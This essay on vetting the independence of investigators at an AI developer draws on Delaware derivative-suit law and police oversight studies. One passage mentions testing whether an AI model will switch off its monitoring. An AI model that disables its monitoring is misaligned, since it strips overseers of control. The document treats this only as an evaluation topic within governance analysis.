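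In the second step, the judge applies the court's own business judgment about what is good for the company and may still refuse to end the suit. *Directors' Business Judgment in Terminating Derivative Suits Subject to Judicial Review* reads Zapata as allowing a suit to end only if the judge independently thinks it should. Later judges have used a more lenient test, asking whether an independent decision-maker could reasonably accept the committee's answer. They disagree about whether this second step is required, but McCormick is inclined to think it essential.

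New York's highest court chose a lighter test in *Auerbach v. Bennett* (1979), two years before Zapata. An audit at General Telephone and Electronics had found more than $11 million in bribes and kickbacks, and some directors had been involved. The board formed a committee of three directors who had joined after the payments, and they concluded that a lawsuit would not serve the company. The court held that judges may examine whether a committee's members were independent and investigated properly, but not how well they weighed the reasons for and against suing.

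Suppose a committee of unconnected directors confirms that a manager hid 12 bad test runs, but recommends doing nothing because publicity would hurt sales. A New York judge who was satisfied with the members and their methods would accept that recommendation, while a Delaware judge could reject it. These separate legal tests may help explain the differences between states that Krishnan and colleagues found.

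### Oracle's two professors

In January 2001 four directors of the software company Oracle sold shares at $30 or more. Larry Ellison, the chief executive, sold about $894 million worth. On 1 March Oracle announced that it had missed its earnings forecast, and the shares fell to $16.88. Shareholders accused the four directors of insider trading.

Oracle's board chose two Stanford professors for its committee. Hector Garcia-Molina chaired the computer science department. Joseph Grundfest taught law and had been a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices insider trading. Both appeared well qualified and independent. They had joined the board after the sales, both had tenure, and there was no evidence that either had to raise money for the university. They charged $250 an hour, less than they could earn elsewhere, and agreed to give up the fees if the court thought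 the money compromised them.

They were also thorough. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the professors themselves took part in the interviews of the accused directors. When one group of shareholders suggested ten more witnesses, the committee interviewed all but one, who refused. The committee met its lawyers 35 times, for 80 hours in total. It wrote a 1,110-page report and concluded that Oracle should not sue anyone.

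The committee disclosed a few links between Stanford and the accused directors, and the shareholders' lawyers uncovered many more. Michael Boskin, one of the accused, was a Stanford professor who had taught Grundfest when Grundfest was a doctoral student. Both were senior fellows of a Stanford economics institute and sat on its steering committee. Donald Lucas, another of the accused, chaired the institute's advisory board, and its conference centre was named after him. He had personally given Stanford $4.1 million, and a family foundation he chaired had given another $11.7 million. He gave $50,000 to the law school in thanks for a speech by Grundfest, and about half of it went to Grundfest's research.

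Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged nearly $10 million to Stanford. He had also discussed funding a $170 million scholarship programme there, and was still talking publicly about a large gift of this kind the summer Oracle was recruiting the professors to its board.

The committee argued that none of this gave the accused directors any power over the professors. Tenure protected their jobs, Stanford had 1,700 other professors, and its endowment was far larger than Lucas's gifts. The committee also said that many of the ties could not have influenced its members because they had not known about them.

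Strine agreed that nobody controlled the professors, but thought control was the wrong test. Under that test, a wealthy man could investigate his brother as long as neither needed the other's money. People also act out of friendship, loyalty and a wish to keep their standing among colleagues. A professor would find it awkward to accuse a fellow professor, or a donor whose name is on the conference centre, of insider trading. The committee's ignorance of the ties did not help its case, because Oracle should have looked for them before appointing anyone, and investigators who overlook their own connections to the accused do not inspire confidence.

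Strine's objection was that the ties would have been on Grundfest's mind whichever way he leaned. Strine did not conclude that the professors had gone easy on anyone, and Grundfest might even have been tougher on his old teacher than a stranger would have been. Grundfest was half of the committee and its more active member, so doubt about him alone was enough to defeat the committee's claim to independence. Strine let the lawsuit continue without deciding whether the committee's conclusions were reasonable.

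A thorough inquiry cannot make up for a tie that puts the investigator's independence in doubt, because the tie can affect parts of the inquiry that others cannot easily check. The professors had to decide whether Ellison and the others were truthful about what they had known. An investigator inclined to believe a witness may ask fewer follow-up questions, and nobody reading the transcript can tell what a more sceptical person would have asked. The engineer's complaint also depends on whether the manager honestly thought the test unreliable, and an investigator could read every draft and message and still misjudge that out of loyalty.

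Oracle's committee may well have been right about the facts. In 2004, after the shareholders had gathered their own evidence, Strine ruled for the defendants without a trial, and the Delaware Supreme Court later affirmed. Oracle had paid for a 1,110-page report that could not end the case, when it could have appointed professors from a university with weaker ties to the accused.

### Two committees that passed

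In May 2015, three El Pollo Loco executives and the company's largest shareholder, an investment vehicle called Trimaran Pollo Partners, sold about $130 million of stock. Kevin Diep, another shareholder, alleged that the sellers had traded on inside information and that executives had concealed that higher menu prices were hurting sales. Dean Kehler, an El Pollo Loco director and co-founder of the firm that managed the vehicle, was among those who authorised the vehicle's sale.

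Kehler had recruited two of the three committee members to the board. William Floyd sat with him on a nursing school's 30-member board, which met three or four times a year. Carol Lynton had known Kehler's wife at college, had worked with him briefly at Lehman Brothers in the 1980s, and had dined with the couple about twenty times since then. The lower court thought Floyd's tie was plainly too weak to matter and that Lynton's was a closer call. It found her independent because the friendship was based mostly on children who were now adults, and because she had a professional reputation to protect. The Supreme Court agreed. As it stated the test, a member is not independent if they would rather risk their reputation than their relationship with the person under investigation.

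The judges disagreed about what Floyd and Lynton had done as directors. In 2016, before the committee existed, the company joined a motion arguing that Diep's claims had no merit, while both were on the board. The majority found that they had at most attended a meeting where directors discussed the motion, and had taken no substantive part in the decision to file it. The dissent, as summarised in the law firm Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court analyzes SLC independence* (2022), reasoned that the board had at least tacitly approved the motion, because somebody must have authorised it, the board had discussed it and no director had objected. On that view, the two directors had already taken a side on the questions they later investigated.

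Seitz wrote the majority opinion, but in the lecture a year later called the case a "prime example" of boards testing how much conflict the courts will allow, and urged boards to stop doing this.

Carvana's committee members, Michael Maroone and Neha Parikh, had weaker personal ties to the accused, but both had voted for the deal in dispute. Neither had known the accused, controlling shareholders Ernest Garcia II and Ernest Garcia III, before joining the board. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, Carvana raised $600 million by selling new stock to selected investors at $45 a share, and the Garcias bought $50 million of it. The share price reached about $240 by the end of the year, and shareholders alleged that the Garcias had forced through a cheap sale to enrich themselves.

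During the seven-month investigation, the committee's lawyers reviewed more than 100,000 pages of documents and interviewed 16 witnesses. The committee cleared the Garcias in a 170-page report. The shareholders objected that Carvana's management had recommended the law firm, that Maroone had wanted minimal involvement, and that neither member could remember much about the investigation when questioned.

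McCormick rejected all three objections. Management had suggested two firms but left the committee free to choose any other. Maroone's lack of enthusiasm was "perhaps too honest", but there was no evidence that it had affected his work. The members' poor memory did not matter because the report recorded the details. The members had voted to approve the deal, but in Delaware that does not by itself prevent a director from judging it fairly later.

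| | Oracle | El Pollo Loco | Carvana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee members | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Main ties to the accused | Shared employer, former teacher, gifts to the employer | Shared nursing-school board, long family friendship | None before joining the board, minor business dealings later |
| Part in the disputed events | None | None, but two were directors when the company sought dismissal | Both voted for the share sale |
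| Witnesses interviewed | 70 | 14 | 16 |
| Length of report | 1,110 pages | 377 pages | 170 pages |
| Result | Failed | Passed | Passed |

The committee that interviewed the most witnesses and wrote the longest report was the only one to fail the independence test. Its members still worked at Stanford and had ties to three of the four accused directors, two of whom were sources of large gifts to the university. Many of these ties came out only after the committee had reported, whereas El Pollo Loco's committee disclosed its members' ties at the start.

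Even so, the El Pollo Loco decision is hard to reconcile with Oracle. Many people would find it harder to accuse a friend of thirty years than a donor to their employer, and Garcia-Molina seems to have been less close to any of the accused than Lynton was to the Kehlers. Strine admitted that Delaware courts had been inconsistent about friendship. A company that wants outsiders to believe its findings should aim for a committee that would pass under Oracle, because one that barely passes in court may not convince them.

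### Delaware's 2025 changes and where AI developers are incorporated

Stock exchanges have their own rules on which directors count as independent. According to Seitz, these rules are only a start because they miss conflicts that arise from a particular situation. Delaware courts gave them little weight in 2023, but the state's legislature gave them much more in March 2025, when it amended the corporation law to make it easier for companies to defend deals with their own directors and controlling shareholders. If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the exchange's rules, courts must now presume that the director has no disqualifying interest in a deal to which they are not a party, unless a challenger presents substantial and specific facts showing otherwise. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy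 Group* in early 2026.

The amendments probably do not apply to special litigation committees. The presumption appears in a section about approving deals in which insiders have an interest, and a committee deciding whether to end a lawsuit is not approving such a deal. If so, the company still bears the burden of proof under Zapata. Company lawyers might argue that a director who counts as disinterested for one purpose should count as disinterested for the other. The amendments also protect more deals from challenge, so fewer lawsuits may get far enough for a board to need a committee.

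Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are Delaware public benefit corporations, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. xAI, the main exception, began as a Nevada company, and its parent, SpaceX, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Nevada's Supreme Court chose New York's test over Delaware's in 2017. In Texas, a judge must dismiss a derivative suit if independent and disinterested directors made a reasonable inquiry and decided in good faith that the suit should end. Texas has no equivalent of Zapata's second step, so a committee at SpaceX would probably face less scrutiny than one at Anthropic.

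### Ties to check at an AI developer

The engineer cannot ask a Delaware judge to vet the investigator, because the Zapata test applies only when a shareholder has sued. A developer can still borrow the test, including its burden of proof. The developer would then have to show that its investigator is independent, and the engineer would not have to prove otherwise.

Delaware's test needs one change before it can be used for safety complaints. Judges ask whether a committee member can put the company's interests first, so they have little reason to worry about a member who owns the company's shares. In a safety investigation, a large shareholding should count against an investigator.

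With that change, the cases suggest five things to check before appointing anyone:

- **Shares, options and pay.** How much would the candidate lose if the finding hurt the company? The answer depends on the candidate's other income and wealth. The Delaware Supreme Court once found no sign that a seat on Facebook's board was financially important to Peter Thiel, who was already very rich. The same seat could matter a great deal to a professor.
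- **Reporting lines.** Who can dismiss, promote or reappoint the candidate? A compliance officer who reports to the executive who approved the release should not investigate it. Past dependence counts too. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed customers, the Delaware Supreme Court held that one director could not impartially decide whether to sue the founding family, because he owed them a 28-year career. Early employees of an AI company may owe its founders as much.
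- **Part in the disputed decision.** Did the candidate approve the release, edit the safety report or defend either in public? At HealthSouth, the chairman of a special litigation committee announced in a press release that the chief executive was innocent before the committee had investigated. Developers should be stricter here than the court was with Carvana. The Carvana suit accused the Garcias of enriching themselves, whereas someone who voted to release a model would be investigating their own decision.
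- **Friendships and shared institutions.** Has the candidate worked, studied, invested or lived with the subject, and does the developer fund the candidate's employer? Delaware judges have treated joint ownership of an aeroplane as a sign of close friendship. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a start-up that two people founded together or a university laboratory that runs on the developer's money.
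- **The law firm's hopes of future work.** Past bills are easy to check. The firm advising Oracle's committee had done a modest amount of work for Oracle about six years earlier, and the shareholders did not challenge its independence. Hopes leave no record, and a large AI developer with many lawsuits is a client that most firms would like to have. The developer could ask the firm to agree in advance not to take other work from it for several years.

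The test should also consider how much of the lead partner's business comes from the developer, because a check on the firm as a whole can miss a partner's dependence. A developer that pays $4 million a year accounts for only 0.4% of the revenue of a firm that earns $1 billion, but half the business of a partner who brings in $8 million.

The company should consider all of an investigator's ties together. Strine thought Ellison's links to Stanford might not have been enough on their own, but they added to the doubts that Boskin's and Lucas's ties had already raised.

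An investigator with no ties to the developer can decide whether the manager hid the result, with advice from technical experts who have declared their own ties. This answers the objection that a strict test of independence would exclude everyone who understands the subject. Oracle's committee made a similar argument, warning that companies would struggle to recruit academics as directors. Strine was not persuaded, because so many professors worked at other universities. The objection is stronger in AI, where far fewer people can judge a test of whether a model will switch off its monitoring, and many of them have worked for a developer or taken its money.

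### Checking one candidate

Suppose the developer is listed on a stock exchange and wants one of its outside directors to investigate the engineer's complaint. The director is a computer science professor who earns a university salary of $250,000 and has never met the manager who edited the safety report. The developer would pay the professor $60,000 for the investigation.

The professor also holds options to buy 20,000 of the developer's shares at $50 each. The shares now trade at $200, so exercising the options would yield a profit of $3 million, or 12 years' salary.

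If the professor finds that the company published a misleading safety report, the share price might fall by 10%, to $180. The options would then be worth $2.6 million, and the professor would have lost $400,000, which is more than a year and a half's salary and over six times the fee. Even if the professor sees only a one-in-four chance of such a fall, the expected loss is $100,000, still more than the fee.

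Selling the shares first might be insider trading, because the professor already knows about a complaint that could move the price. Giving up the options would remove the stake, but few people would give up $3 million for a job that pays $60,000.

The other checks raise further doubts. The professor does not report to any executive, but the chief executive recruited the professor to the board. The professor also attended the meeting where the board heard about the release, and the minutes record no objections. The majority in the El Pollo Loco case might accept that, but the dissent probably would not. The developer also gives the professor's department $2 million a year in free computing. None of it goes to the professor's research, but colleagues depend on it, much as Grundfest's colleagues benefited from Lucas's gifts.

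A second candidate, a retired judge, owns 100 shares in the developer, worth $20,000 in total. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the judge $2,000. The judge has no other connection to the company, its executives or the manager, and had nothing to do with the release. The shareholding is worth disclosing but is probably too small to influence someone with a judge's pension.

The judge knows much less than the professor about testing AI models, and would need an expert to explain whether a reasonable person could dismiss 12 bad runs out of 200 as unreliable. That expert should go through the same checks. If every suitable expert has some tie to the developer, the judge could ask two with different ties and record what each said.

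## What companies' own committees have concluded

The committees at Oracle, El Pollo Loco and Carvana each concluded that its company should drop the lawsuit. For decades, nearly every legal scholar who wrote about special litigation committees believed that such committees always did this. If so, vetting the members would achieve little, because even directors with no ties to the accused would side with them.

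Myers (2009), in *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees*, traces much of this belief to a 1982 survey by the law professor James Cox in the Duke Law Journal. Cox found about twenty reported court cases, and in all but one the committee had decided that the suit was not in the company's interest. By 1988 he had found 44 decisions, and only one committee had recommended pursuing the claims.

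Reported cases are a poor sample because judges usually write opinions when somebody objects. A shareholder will object if the committee wants to end the suit, and a defendant will object if it wants to continue. When everybody agrees to settle, there is often no dispute for a judge to write about. Cox's method was therefore likely to miss committees that had made the accused pay.

### Decisions that never reached a court opinion

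Myers avoided this problem by searching companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and found 97 decisions from 1993 to 2006. Committees sought to dismiss every claim in 58 of them (60%), settled at least one claim in 29 and pursued at least one in 10. Only 27 of the 97 decisions appeared in reported cases. In those 27, committees sought dismissal 74% of the time and settled 7% of the time. In the other 70, they sought dismissal 54% of the time and settled 39% of the time.

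This way of counting makes the committees look better than they should, because one that settled with a junior manager and dropped its claims against nine directors would count as having settled. Myers therefore also looked at how much money the companies recovered. The median was 0.75% of the company's value when the committee pursued claims, 0.25% when it settled, and nothing when it sought dismissal. For a company worth $10 billion, the first two figures would be $75 million and $25 million. All ten committees that pursued claims won a settlement or judgment against at least some defendants.

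One explanation is that committees pursue strong claims, settle close ones and drop weak ones. But Myers acknowledges that the size of a recovery may be a poor measure of the claim's strength. A defendant whom the company itself is suing has little hope of getting out of the case early, and may pay more for that reason alone.

### A larger study that found bias

Krishnan and colleagues were more critical. In the 384 cases they studied, committees filed a report 60% of the time. Of those reports, 73% recommended dismissal and 20% recommended pursuing the claims, settling them or a mixture of the two. Yet 40% of all 384 cases ended in a settlement. The average settlement was about $24.5 million and the median was about $6 million.

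Committees recommended settling or pursuing claims in only 12% of cases. Krishnan and colleagues see the gap between 12% and 40% as a sign of strong bias against suits that turned out to be valuable.

The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 12% covers only written recommendations and many committees never make one. In *Corporate Governance in the Courtroom*, Erickson (2010) studied 182 suits in federal courts and found that companies had formed committees in 41. In 24 of those, the case settled or a judge dismissed it before the committee reported.

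A settlement also doesn't prove that the claim had merit, since companies sometimes settle to end a nuisance suit. Myers could trace the outcome of 53 of the decisions to seek dismissal. In 28 of them the parties settled anyway, but the median recovery for the company was zero. Some of the committees that Krishnan and colleagues studied may likewise have been right to see little value in suits that later settled.

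### Why the percentages differ

| | Cox | Myers | Krishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Reported court cases | Securities filings | Publicly available records |
| Period | Up to 1982 | 1993–2006 | 1990–2015 |
| Number of cases | About 20 | 97 | 384 |
| Committee sought dismissal | All but one | 60% of decisions | 73% of reports, 43% of all cases |
| Committee sought to pursue or settle | One | 40% of decisions | 20% of reports, 12% of all cases |
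| Suits that ended in settlement | Not counted | 70% | 40% |

The two modern studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Myers often had to infer that a committee had chosen to settle, because the filings showed only that the case had settled after the company appointed a committee. If none of the 29 settlements was the committee's decision, committees sought dismissal in 58 of the remaining 68 cases, or 85%. The share of committees seeking dismissal in Myers's sample is therefore between 60% and 85%, a range that includes the 73% Krishnan and colleagues found.

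The figures for how the suits ended are harder to reconcile. Myers's sample came from companies that file with the Commission, and those that choose to disclose a committee's work may be unusually willing to hold directors to account. About a quarter of the committees in the larger study were at companies without public shareholders, and the study ran for nine years after Myers's data ended. These differences could explain some, but perhaps not all, of the gap between 70% and 40%.

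A committee can also recommend dismissal without finding the accused innocent. Erickson found that several committees concluded individual defendants had done something wrong but still advised against suing because of the cost or the bad publicity. The committee at UnitedHealth, a health insurer, thought some claims against a former chief executive might have merit, but it also weighed the expense of a lawsuit and the distraction to the business. The share of committees that believed the accused were innocent must therefore be lower than the share that recommended dismissal.

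Outsiders cannot always tell which reason led a committee to its conclusion. The committee at Rambus, a chip company, published its conclusions without the factual findings behind them, because shareholders suing the company for fraud could have used those findings.

### Biased committees or weak lawsuits

Neither study can show how often committees were wrong, because nobody knows which claims were true. If 27 of 100 lawsuits were justified, a fair committee would recommend dismissing the other 73. If 60 were justified, a biased committee could also recommend dismissing 73, made up of all 40 unjustified suits and 33 justified ones. These numbers are invented, but an outsider who sees only a real committee's recommendations can't tell whether it was fair either.

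Krishnan and colleagues raise the objection that defence lawyers may use committees mainly to get rid of weak suits, in which case even a fair committee would dismiss a high share of them. Two points count against this objection, though neither rules it out. Many of the suits have already survived an attempt to have a judge throw them out, and a shareholder's lawyer who is paid only for winning has little reason to keep fighting a committee over a hopeless claim.

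One way around the problem is to study misconduct that leaves evidence outside the lawsuit. *Do the merits matter?* (Curtis and Myers, 2016) examines options backdating, in which a company falsifies the date on which it granted stock options to make them worth more to executives. If a company's share price repeatedly falls just before the recorded grant dates and rises just after them, the pattern is unlikely to be luck. Curtis and Myers could therefore estimate how likely a company was to have backdated options, whether or not anyone had sued it.

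Researchers found that the likelihood of backdating was an important factor in settlements and in the use of committees, so both were connected to what companies had probably done. Committees recommended dismissal in only eight of the 39 backdating cases that had one. The other 31 did not necessarily recommend action, since some may never have reported. Even so, eight is far fewer than there would be if committees always sided with the accused, as the old belief held.

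Committees investigating backdating may have found it unusually hard to be lenient. Newspapers had published lists of suspected companies, and anyone with share prices and grant dates could check the pattern, so a director who cleared the executives risked looking foolish. Nobody outside the developer could run a similar check on the engineer's 12 bad runs.

### Whether court scrutiny changes what committees do

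Krishnan and colleagues tried to tell whether committees' recommendations reflect bias or weak lawsuits by comparing states. If committees simply receive weak cases everywhere, their recommendations should not depend much on how closely judges will review them, which varies by state. Iowa's Supreme Court refused to defer to committees, while courts in California, Colorado and Minnesota followed New York's light review.

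In the states that review committees least closely, committees were more likely to recommend dismissal. Suits there were also more likely to end in dismissal instead of settlement, and less likely to produce a large settlement. Delaware, which reviews committees more closely, had the lowest rates of both recommended and actual dismissals.

The difference in recommendations matters most because a committee makes its recommendation before the judge rules, whereas a stricter judge will grant fewer dismissals anyway. If committees recommend dismissal less often in states where judges review more strictly, their members may be adjusting their work to the review they expect.

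It makes sense to expect a review, because judges do reject committees' requests. Myers found 32 rulings on committees' requests to dismiss lawsuits. Judges refused ten of the requests and granted two only in part. Two cases in Financier Worldwide's *Special litigation committees* (2026) show how much still depends on the state. In Indiana, an appeals court presumed that a committee was independent, and a shareholder's claim that two members were "longtime friends" was not enough to overcome that presumption. In Delaware, a judge refused to end a suit involving the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase because one of the committee's two members had close ties to a defendant's venture capital firm. The member had testified that he would sue the defendants without hesitation, but the judge considered this irrelevant.

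The comparison between states assumes that committees in different states receive similar cases, which may not be true. Krishnan and colleagues adjusted for the type of claim, but two suits that both allege disloyalty can differ greatly in strength. The researchers also report that defence lawyers seem to take advantage of the differences between states when shareholders sue in several places at once. The study understates the effect of scrutiny if companies facing strict judges form committees only when the suit is weak, and overstates it if lenient states had weaker suits.

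Evidence from before and after Delaware's 2003 Oracle decision is inconclusive. Krishnan and colleagues found that Delaware suits over disloyalty or backdating were more likely to settle after the decision. But the backdating scandal broke only in 2006, so there were few earlier cases to compare. Myers found that committees across all states sought dismissal in 12 of 17 decisions in 2001 and 2002 (71%), and in 19 of 36 from 2003 to 2006 (53%). With samples this small, the drop could easily be due to chance.

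The comparison between states is therefore the best evidence that scrutiny changes what committees do. It makes the claim likely but doesn't prove it, and it gives no good estimate of how large the effect is.

### Committees with no court to review them

A committee investigating the engineer's complaint would have no judge reviewing its work, so it would usually face less scrutiny than one in the most lenient state. If Krishnan and colleagues are right, a developer should expect the committee's directors to favour the manager more than they would if they knew a judge would read their report. Choosing directors with no ties to the manager would help, but it would not replace a judge's review.

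Safety complaints also tend to involve the kind of harm that committees are least suited to judge. *Special Litigation Committees in Caremark Cases* (Shapira, 2024) examines suits that accuse directors of failing to oversee a company's conduct. Shapira thinks it may be reasonable to let independent directors decide whether to sue insiders who enriched themselves at the company's expense, but he sees much less reason to do so when insiders enriched the company at other people's expense.

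Shapira's example is the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen. A subsidiary collected the excess liquid left in vials of cancer drugs, which was not meant for patients, and repackaged it in syringes to sell. The company paid hundreds of millions of dollars in criminal and civil fines. A judge let a shareholder suit go ahead after finding signs that directors had ignored warnings. The board then appointed a new director as a committee of one. The director decided that the suit was not in the company's interest, and in 2023 the court agreed to end it. An appeal was pending when Shapira wrote.

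The engineer's manager may have done something similar on a smaller scale. Leaving out the 12 bad runs would have helped the company release its model on time while customers and the public bore the risk. To keep a committee from excusing this for the company's sake, the developer can ask the committee only whether the manager hid the result and whether the safety report was misleading.

*Information and Deterrence in Shareholder Derivative Litigation* uses a formal model to show that letting a committee dismiss suits can make a company worse off, even if the committee is unbiased and knows more than anyone else about whether a suit is worthwhile. This is because the company can no longer commit in advance to pursuing misconduct. A manager who expects the company to drop any case that would be expensive or embarrassing has less reason to behave well. At an AI developer, the most serious safety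 violations are likely to be among the most embarrassing.

Who appoints the committee also matters. Weidner (2022), in *The Unfortunate Role of Special Litigation Committees in LLCs*, criticises a model law for limited liability companies that often lets a majority of the accused choose the committee's members. The law's drafters also intended judges to apply New York's light review. An AI developer's arrangement would be even weaker if the executives who approved the release chose the investigator and nobody reviewed the result.

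A developer that wants the benefit of outside scrutiny has to arrange it before the investigation starts. A reviewer who arrives after the report is finished can reject bad reasoning but cannot make the committee go back and ask the manager harder questions. Committee members have a reason to ask those questions themselves if they know from the first day that an outsider will read the drafts, messages and interview notes and can reject their conclusion.

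## Internal investigators, outside investigators and outside reviewers compared

A developer can bring outsiders into an inquiry at several points. Outsiders gather the evidence in an outside investigation, while in an outside review they check the conclusion after insiders have gathered the evidence. An outside office can also be limited to receiving complaints and deciding which deserve an investigation. A developer that wanted people to believe its answer to the engineer's complaint could choose any of these, but they differ in cost and in how much company material outsiders would see.

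American cities have used all three arrangements to handle complaints about their police. The Council on Criminal Justice cites research on 97 civilian oversight bodies. About 40% mainly review investigations the police have finished, 35% investigate complaints themselves, and 25% audit or monitor broader patterns. *Management of Police Misconduct Investigations*, an unfinished working draft by Ba, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), counts 69 civilian bodies with a role in complaints across the 100 largest police agencies. Of these, 59 can receive complaints and 46 can investigate independently.

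### Eight cities and five complaint systems

The most direct comparison comes from Terrill and Ingram (2015), in *Citizen Complaints Against the Police*. They collected two years of complaints from each of eight cities, between late 2004 and early 2008. They counted every allegation separately, so accusing two officers of both rudeness and improper force counted as four. They excluded uninvestigated complaints, complaints from inside the department, and complaints about unidentified officers.

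That left 5,563 allegations. Investigators sustained 10.9% of them, but only 1.9% of those about force. The cities used five different systems.

| System | Cities | Allegations | Sustained | Estimated chance for an allegation about neither force nor rudeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal affairs alone | Fort Wayne, Columbus | 1,967 | 11.8% | 17% |
| Internal affairs or the officer's commanders | Colorado Springs | 813 | 10.0% | 15% |
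| The same, with outside review | St. Petersburg, Knoxville, Charlotte-Mecklenburg | 769 | 18.6% | 26% |
| The same, with an independent intake office | Portland | 1,285 | 2.2% | 4% |
| Internal affairs and independent investigators | Albuquerque | 729 | 16.5% | 20% |

In the three cities with outside review, civilian boards only reviewed final decisions or heard appeals and did not investigate. Even so, after adjusting for whether an allegation concerned force or rudeness, Terrill and Ingram found that the odds of investigators sustaining it were 78% higher in those cities than under internal affairs alone. Compared with internal affairs alone, the odds were 80% lower in Portland and not significantly different in Colorado Springs or Albuquerque.

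Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 17% chance means odds of about 0.20. Raising those odds by 78% gives 0.36, or a 26% chance, so outside review was associated with a chance a little over one and a half times as high. For force, the same calculation raises the chance from about 2% to just under 4%.

Terrill and Ingram suggest that a police department behaves differently when it knows that outsiders will look at its decisions. Krishnan and colleagues found that corporate committees recommend fewer dismissals where judges review them more strictly, which fits the same explanation.

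In a second analysis, the odds of a sustained finding were 39% lower when an officer's own commanders handled an allegation than when internal affairs did. An allegation with a 16% chance of being sustained under internal affairs would have had about an 11% chance under a commander. Commanders may be too close to their officers to be impartial. They may also understand the job better and recognise more often that an officer did nothing wrong.

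The investigators also handled different kinds of cases. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, commanders investigated 69 of the 72 allegations of rudeness but only 12 of the 126 force allegations with a recorded investigator. The analysis adjusted for these two types but had no direct measure of how serious each allegation was. If commanders received the less serious allegations, they could look more lenient than they were.

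At an AI developer, the manager's own boss is the equivalent of an officer's commander. The developer should keep the engineer's complaint away from the boss, even if the boss would judge it fairly, because an outsider who saw the boss clear the manager could not tell whether the reason was loyalty or good judgment.

### How much depends on St. Petersburg

St. Petersburg sustained 29.4% of allegations, about twice the rate in Knoxville (14.4%) or Charlotte-Mecklenburg (13.2%). Excluding St. Petersburg lowers the raw rate for cities with outside review from 18.6% to 13.5%, not far above the 11.8% for internal affairs alone.

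The raw rates are a little unfair to the other two cities because more than half of their allegations concerned force or rudeness, which investigators in the eight cities combined sustained less often than other allegations. After adjusting for this and for who investigated, Terrill and Ingram still found that the odds of an allegation being sustained were about twice as high in Knoxville as in Columbus, and 75% higher in Charlotte-Mecklenburg than in Columbus.

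However, the difference appears only in some kinds of complaint. Knoxville and Charlotte-Mecklenburg together sustained 26 of 120 allegations of rudeness (22%), compared with 46 of 591 (8%) under internal affairs alone. For allegations about neither force nor rudeness, they sustained 39 of 236 (16.5%), slightly less than the 17.9% under internal affairs alone. This group includes failures to follow rules and procedures, which are the police allegations most like the engineer's. If outside review made investigators more careful, the rate would probably be higher here too, but the raw figures don't show that.

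The comparison group may also be misclassified. Columbus supplied 95% of the allegations classed as investigated by internal affairs alone. But *Assessing Police Use of Force Policy and Outcomes* (Terrill, Paoline and Ingram, 2011), an earlier report from the same project, lists Columbus among the cities where commanders investigated complaints alongside internal affairs. If the earlier report is right, the study had hardly any evidence about internal affairs working alone.

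The sample is also small for comparing complaint systems. The 5,563 allegations came from eight cities with one system each, so they provide only eight observations, and three of the five systems were each used in only one city. Any other difference between Portland and Columbus, such as the police chief or residents' willingness to complain, could look like an effect of the complaint system.

Cities also chose their own systems. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, nearly eight in ten of the 97 oversight bodies began in response to a local crisis over excessive force or racially biased policing. After such a crisis, a city may have more misconduct to find, and its police chief may be under more pressure to find it. Either could raise the sustain rate even if the new board had no effect.

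The 78% figure is therefore better evidence that outside review does not lower the sustain rate than that it raises the rate by any particular amount.

### Portland's low sustain rate

Portland's 2.2% is probably low in large part because of how the city recorded outcomes, so it is weaker evidence against an independent intake office than it appears. Terrill and colleagues note that almost 25% of Portland's outcomes were still pending when they collected the data. Almost 45% were "service complaints", minor rule violations that a supervisor resolved. In the other cities, a similar violation could have led to a sustained finding and a mild penalty.

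The 2015 analysis excluded pending cases from its odds calculation but counted every outcome other than "sustained" as a failure to sustain. Without the pending cases and the service complaints, Portland's 28 sustained allegations are roughly 7% of the remainder, which is still low but much less extreme.

OpenAI's two routes for complaints could have the same effect. If Compliance treated most complaints as safety concerns, which do not lead to a formal investigation, OpenAI's sustain rate would be very low even though it had cleared nobody.

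The Portland Independent Police Review Division's *Annual Report 2005–2006* shows that the intake office dismissed 57% of the complaints it screened in 2005 and 64% in 2006, often because the conduct described would not have broken any rule. This screening should have raised the sustain rate, because police investigators received fewer hopeless complaints.

In 2006, the share of fully investigated complaints with at least one sustained allegation rose from 10% (5 of 48) to 38% (18 of 47). Screening out weak cases can raise this percentage, but it cannot increase the number of complaints that investigators sustain. That number more than tripled, even though the public made fewer complaints than the year before. The previous year's number was unusually low, but 18 was also 50% more than the earlier record of 12.

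The office had begun to do much more than intake. Before 2005, internal affairs sent a finished file to the accused officer's commander and a summary to the office at the same time. If the office then wanted more work, internal affairs was sometimes reluctant to take the file back from a commander who had started reading it. From 2005, internal affairs waited for the office's approval before sending the commander the file, and it agreed to every request the new director made for further investigation. The director also started to challenge commanders who wanted to clear their officers.

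These changes gave Portland a strong form of outside review, and a committee of citizen volunteers also heard appeals. Terrill and Ingram classed Portland as a city with independent intake, which leaves out this outside review, though it may have been the most important part of the system.

The Portland Independent Police Review Division was describing its own success, the numbers are small, and it gives some of the credit to police leaders who cared more about accountability. But this evidence compares a city with itself, which removes many of the differences between cities that complicate the eight-city study. It suggests that a reviewer should see the file before anybody decides the case, and should be able to require more investigation.

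Public complaints in Portland fell by 54.4% over the period that *Reducing public complaints and use of force* (2016) covers, and officers' reports of using force fell by 65.4% between 2008 and 2014. Complaints could have fallen because residents had given up on complaining, but the fall in force reports makes it more likely that officers were behaving better, even though Portland had the lowest sustain rate of the eight cities.

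### Outside investigators in Albuquerque

Albuquerque was the only one of the eight cities where outsiders gathered evidence themselves. An independent office investigated 574 of the 729 allegations, and internal affairs handled the rest. The city's sustain rate of 16.5% was higher than Knoxville's or Charlotte-Mecklenburg's.

Terrill and Ingram report no significant difference between Albuquerque's system and internal affairs alone, but their data are consistent with either a useful improvement or none. They estimated that the odds were 22% higher in Albuquerque, and their figures imply a margin of error from about 3% lower to about 55% higher.

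Within the city, the odds were 20% lower when the independent office investigated than when internal affairs did, but the margin of error was wider still, from 50% lower to 28% higher. The office was supposed to take serious allegations and leave minor ones to internal affairs, so the two groups were not handling similar cases.

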